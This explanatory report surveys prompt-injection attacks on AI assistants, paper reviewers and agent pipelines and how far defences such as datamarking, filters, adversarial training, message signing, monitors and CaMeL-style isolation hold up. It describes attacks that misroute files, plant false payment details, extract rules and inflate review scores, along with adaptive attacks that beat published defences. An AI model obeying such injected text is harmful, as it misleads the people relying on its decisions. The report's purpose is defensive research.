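Unlike most tests of defences, the municipal-aid study classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. The assistant it tested summarises each application, extracts data, routes the file, checks the requirements and proposes an eligibility decision. The researchers ran 3,000 attack trials with a fixed set of texts, using the rules of three real aid schemes and four inexpensive models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small.

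Three defences were tested separately and together. Datamarking inserts a marker between the words of the applicant's text so that the model can recognise it as untrusted. Delimiting encloses that text and adds an instruction for the model to give it less authority. The third defence, a filter, is a simple program that screens the text for injected commands. The table shows how many attacks succeeded in each set of 100 trials.

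| What the attacker wanted | No defence | Datamarking | Delimiting | Filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Reveal internal decision rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
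| Obtain an unjustified eligibility proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With all three defences, the overall attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 2.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first three rows, where successes fell from 81 to 2. For false summaries and false requirements combined, successes fell only from 14 to 12.

Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the filter detects an order to archive a file but has no basis for blocking a plausible income figure. None of the defences checks whether a figure in the summary came from the official form or from an attachment the applicant wrote. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because few of these attacks succeeded and the model that graded the results tended to overcount false summaries.

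Only 5 of 500 attempts produced an unjustified eligibility proposal as the final verdict (last row), and none of the 100 undefended attempts did. This may be because the correct income remained in an official field, where the model could compare it with the false one. The purchasing system has no such field for the certificate, so its verdicts may be easier to change.

Datamarking also led to more errors in honest applicants' files. Without any defence, the assistant got every field right in 80.5% of legitimate cases. Datamarking reduced this to 59.0%, whether used alone or with other defences. The filter alone caused no loss. At those rates, using all three defences on 10,000 applications would introduce errors into about 2,150 more files than using none. If 100 of the applications contained an attack, all three together would stop about 14 of them, only three more than the filter alone.

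### Training models to rank instructions by source

A developer can train a model to obey its operator and ignore orders in outside text. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which separate the instruction from the data in each training example and reward the model for following only the instruction. A typical example asks for a summary of a document that contains an unrelated order. The preferred answer summarises the document, and the rejected answer carries out the order.

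The model learns the distinction from examples, so it can still misclassify a new text. Ye and colleagues found that style influenced a model's classification of a text's source more than the tag did. This training also offers little protection against data injection, because a model can rank every instruction correctly and still treat a false certificate date as true.

Xin and colleagues trained a reviewer to keep its scores stable. An attacking model wrote 8 to 12 sentences to insert into a paper and earned a reward whenever the reviewer's score rose. The researchers then trained the reviewer to prefer its review of the clean paper over its review of the manipulated one. They repeated the cycle, so the attacker and the reviewer adapted to each other. The table shows how two attacking models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, affected decisions on ICLR 2024 papers.

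| Reviewer's training | Attacker | Weak papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | None | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| None against attacks | 4 billion | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| None against attacks | 8 billion | 56.4% | 14.7% |
| One round | 4 billion | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| One round | 8 billion | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Repeated rounds | None | 29.5% | 36.7% |
| Repeated rounds | 4 billion | 38.2% | 33.7% |
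| Repeated rounds | 8 billion | 45.3% | 21.6% |

The larger attacker raised wrongful acceptances by 26 percentage points for the original reviewer and by 16 points for the one with repeated training, so the defence removed about 40% of the increase. Most of that benefit came from the first round of training; further rounds lowered wrongful acceptances by only another 1 to 2 points. The training did no harm on clean papers, where the reviewer rejected fewer good ones than before. But even without an attack, it accepted nearly a third of the weak papers, so it would be a poor sole judge.

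### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Suppose a filter blocks 98 of 100 known injection texts. A test with that list gives an attack success rate of 2%, but an attacker who discovers the two texts that get through can send only those. The filter's designer can also study the list in advance, so the result may not hold for new texts that an attacker writes after studying the filter.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks revised for each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

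Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk, because they usually let the attacker try many texts against the defended system. The supplier submits only one PDF, though it can practise on other models. Xin and colleagues trained their attacker on an open reviewer and then used its texts unchanged on 300 papers and three commercial models.

| Reviewer | Weak papers accepted, clean | Weak papers accepted, attacked | Average score, clean | Average score, attacked |
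|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.5% | 86.2% | 5.28 | 7.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.9% | 84.1% | 5.24 | 7.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 51.6% | 5.56 | 6.17 |

The result for GPT-5.4 is the most informative because the model looked almost immune to the best-known type of injection but was clearly vulnerable to text that another model had learned to write. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a fixed command to give a positive review promoted at most 5% of the low-scoring papers with GPT-5.4. The two experiments used different acceptance thresholds, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

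### How current models fare

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests differ in who attacks, how often and through what kind of software.

| Test and who ran it | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in outside content, by OpenAI | Average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
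| General benchmark, by the security company Gray Swan | Up to 15 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Coding, by Anthropic with Gray Swan's attack tool | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Graphical interface, by Anthropic | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, by Anthropic | Up to 200 | Claude Opus 4.6 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
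| Public competition, by Gray Swan and partners | About 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's improvement partly to adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for the test in the table, so the test partly measures resistance to the kind of attack the model trained on. The 0.21% comes from this internal test, not from OpenAI's separate evaluation with Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such rates do not give the probability of a breach in ordinary use. In the same test, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%, so the results don't show that a cheaper sub-agent is weaker.

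Several Anthropic models did better than their competitors on the general benchmark. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 failed within 15 attack attempts 2.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 5.9% of the time. Astra's 0.21% is not directly comparable to the 0.2% that Opus 5 scored on a single attempt, because the two figures come from different attackers and tasks.

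The type of software can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that every attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even after 200 attempts, while attacks through a graphical interface often succeeded. A zero success rate in one test may not hold in later ones. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in coding. The newer model probably faced a stronger attack, since such a large decline in resistance would be surprising.

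Participants in the public competition could also adapt their attacks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the British and American government AI institutes, and Gray Swan wrote the analysis (Dziemian et al.). It therefore had broader scrutiny than a company's internal test, although the AI companies were helping to assess their own products. Gray Swan also supplied the general benchmark and the coding attacker, so much of the public evidence depends on one company's methods.

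These tests mostly record harmful actions, so a company that uses Opus 5 or Astra to score suppliers would need to run its own test with paired documents, as in the peer-review research.

### Checks between agents

Paul and Nandy added four defences to the six-agent system that they had attacked:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a list of contributing agents to every message, and agents set aside unsigned messages.
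- A boundary check compares each message with the expected format, limits its length and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- Limited tool access prevents each agent from calling tools that its role does not need.
- A monitor compares the traffic between agents with a map of the permitted routes.

| Defence | User's input | Documents and tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
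|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary check | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the combination cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The second figure doesn't match the table. The categories contain 3, 4, 4 and 3 types of attack, with 50 texts for each type, so the weighted average with all four defences is:

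(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation gives 31.2% for the system without the defences, so the error is probably in the 4.2% figure. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about new attacks. Paul and Nandy refined their texts to get past the agents' written instructions but did not revise them against the four defences. They acknowledge this and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

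The supplier's PDF falls under the column for documents and tool outputs, where the boundary check provided most of the protection. That check looks for instructions. If the reader agent wrote "valid, renewed in April", the record would have the right format and length and contain no instruction. The reader agent would also sign it, and a signature identifies the sender but doesn't test whether the message is true. It is therefore unclear why signing was so effective against attacks that start from a compromised agent, which could normally sign its own messages.

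Safin and colleagues tested signatures and permissions separately. In their pipeline, a validator's approval comes with a signed token valid for one task and one use. Before acting, the executor verifies the token and then checks the action against a fixed policy of allowed actions. When the attacker had the signing key, the token alone gave no protection, while the policy alone blocked every unsafe action. The validator remained compromised in every trial.

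This approach, called structural containment, limits the damage from a bad judgment without correcting the judgment. The policy used in the test agreed with the safety labels on all 60 tasks, so the result shows that the software enforced a correct policy, but not that companies will write correct policies for more complicated work.

To correct the validator's judgment, the team also added an observer to the test with a forged approval in a retrieved document. The observer was another call to the same model, which removed claims of earlier approval before the text reached the validator. It removed the forged claim in 97.2% of trials and deleted nothing from clean documents. The share of legitimate tasks that the pipeline blocked fell from 49% to 7%.

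But the validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none. The forged claim had served as a warning to the validator, and the observer had removed it. The executor's policy stopped all three actions. A scoring system may have no such policy, so it should at least record what it removes and report that someone tried to influence the decision.

### Designs that limit what outside text can do

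The designs with the strongest guarantees restrict what a model can do after it has read outside text, so they don't rely on a model to recognise an attack. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and argues that software, not written instructions, should enforce the boundaries between agents, tools and outside content.

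The dual-model design combines a privileged language model, which can call tools but never sees outside text, with a quarantined one, which reads that text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's results along without showing their contents to the privileged model, which refers to them by name, as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), builds on this design. It would handle the supplier's application as follows:

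1. The privileged model receives the company's request, but not the PDF, and writes a short program. The program extracts certain fields, applies the approval rule and enters the verdict.
2. The quarantined model reads the PDF and fills in the fields.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The certificate status "valid" carries the label "supplier's PDF".
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. It could, for example, refuse to send a payment to an account number that appears only in a supplier's PDF.

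An instruction hidden in the PDF cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model opened the file. The system also records the source of each value, so the company can restrict how the program uses it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the same principle. The table applies each one to the purchasing system.

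| Design | How it works | What the supplier could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the model cannot judge the application either |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading the PDF | The values in those calls, including the score |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated call reads each PDF and returns a limited result | Its own result, but not the reading of other suppliers' PDFs |
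| Dual model | A model without tools reads the PDF | The values that this model returns |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a program before reading the PDF, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system discards text once later steps no longer need it | Anything that survives in the record |

Map-reduce would be useful for ranking. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, each model read ten résumés together, so a sentence in one résumé could affect how the model treated the other nine candidates. Under map-reduce, the model would read each résumé separately, so that sentence could inflate only its own candidate's score. The inflated score could still push an honest candidate out of the top three.

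In *AgentSys*, the main agent sends a separate worker to handle each tool call. The worker reads the outside text and returns only the fields that the main agent requested, and ordinary software rejects anything in the wrong format. Wen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.78% and 4.25% on two benchmarks that test whether agents can be hijacked. Isolation alone, without the system's additional checks, reduced the rate to 2.19% on the first benchmark. The system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about the same as an undefended agent.

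Part of the benefit comes from removing an attack before the agent can read it again. In an ordinary agent, a document stays in the conversation, so the model processes its hidden instruction at every later step. Wen and colleagues found that, in undefended four-step runs, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection appeared in the first step and 6% when it appeared in the third.

### Why a false score passes the permission check

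These designs can prevent a document from causing an unauthorised action, such as a payment that nobody requested. A score is different, because it is supposed to depend on the document. Let v(d) be the verdict on document d. A system in which the supplier's text could not influence the verdict would have

v(d) = v(d′) for any two documents d and d′

and would therefore give every supplier the same verdict. An evaluator has to let the text matter and cannot tell from permissions alone whether it matters for a good reason.

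In the CaMeL version of the purchasing system, the company must set a policy on whether a value labelled "supplier's PDF" may count towards approval. If the policy forbids it, the company can never approve a supplier, because every field comes from a PDF. If the policy allows it, the system accepts the false certificate status along with the true ones. In that case, the quarantined model returns "valid" in the correct format, the program applies the correct rule, and the orchestrator makes an entry it is permitted to make.

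CaMeL's labels would still help if the company required a second source. A policy could accept delivery times from the PDF but a certificate's status only from the issuing body. The protection would then come from evidence the supplier cannot write, and the software could use the labels to detect when that evidence was missing.

### Measures that suit scoring

The company can have a model extract the price, delivery time and certificate date into structured fields, and let ordinary software calculate the score instead of asking the model for one. An order to award the highest score then has no score field to change. Wen and colleagues tested restricted fields against hijacked actions, but not against inflated scores. Structured fields also do little against false facts, such as the hidden skills in Zhang and colleagues' résumés.

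The municipal-aid study graded the assistant's answers with a program that classified each requirement as met, not met or not substantiated. The program counted a requirement as met only if the application included the necessary document. It measured errors, but a company could use the same rule to make decisions. The supplier's sentence about an April renewal would then leave the certificate requirement unsubstantiated. To meet it, the supplier would have to forge the new certificate.

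Checking against an independent source would also address that forgery. Cisneros-González and colleagues propose comparing every figure in a summary with the official fields and rejecting any that conflict, but leave testing to future work. Wang and Mannby tested a related measure, in which orchestrators read the original record themselves, and the orchestrators made no errors.

If some facts have no independent source, a company can limit how much they count. Suppose 60 of the 100 points depend on facts the company has verified elsewhere and 40 on the supplier's own claims. A supplier that earns 25 of the verified points can then reach at most 65, below the threshold of 70, whatever it writes in the PDF. However, an honest new supplier with few verifiable facts may also fall short.

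Separate reader agents help only if they receive different evidence. Xin and colleagues used four reviewers for each paper, all running on the same model. Across 140 papers where their defence worked, the attack reduced the average standard deviation of the four scores from 0.88 to 0.09. After the attack, all four reviewers gave most papers the same score, almost always a 6, the lowest that counts as acceptance. The written reviews remained as varied as before.

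A monitor could flag such sudden agreement, although an excellent paper might also receive four identical scores. An attacker who knew about the monitor could ask for a range of high scores. A second model would be more useful if it read the page images while the first read the extracted text, because hidden text would reach only the first.

A system can also score a document again with a passage removed. For passage i, the effect on the score is

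Δᵢ = s(d) − s(d without i)

where s is the average score over several readings. A large Δᵢ for a sentence that contains no evidence, such as an instruction or a boast, suggests manipulation. Safin and colleagues' observer is a tested example of removing suspicious text, but it acted on a validator's approvals, not on scores. Wen and colleagues describe another relative of this method, called MELON, which reruns an agent with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the outside text is probably directing it.

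Testing every page of a 40-page PDF this way, with three readings of each version, would take 123 readings instead of 3. Removing only the text that is invisible on the page would take 6, but would miss visible claims. The page-by-page test can also miss a claim that the supplier repeats. If the false renewal appears on three pages, removing one leaves the other two, and the score hardly changes.
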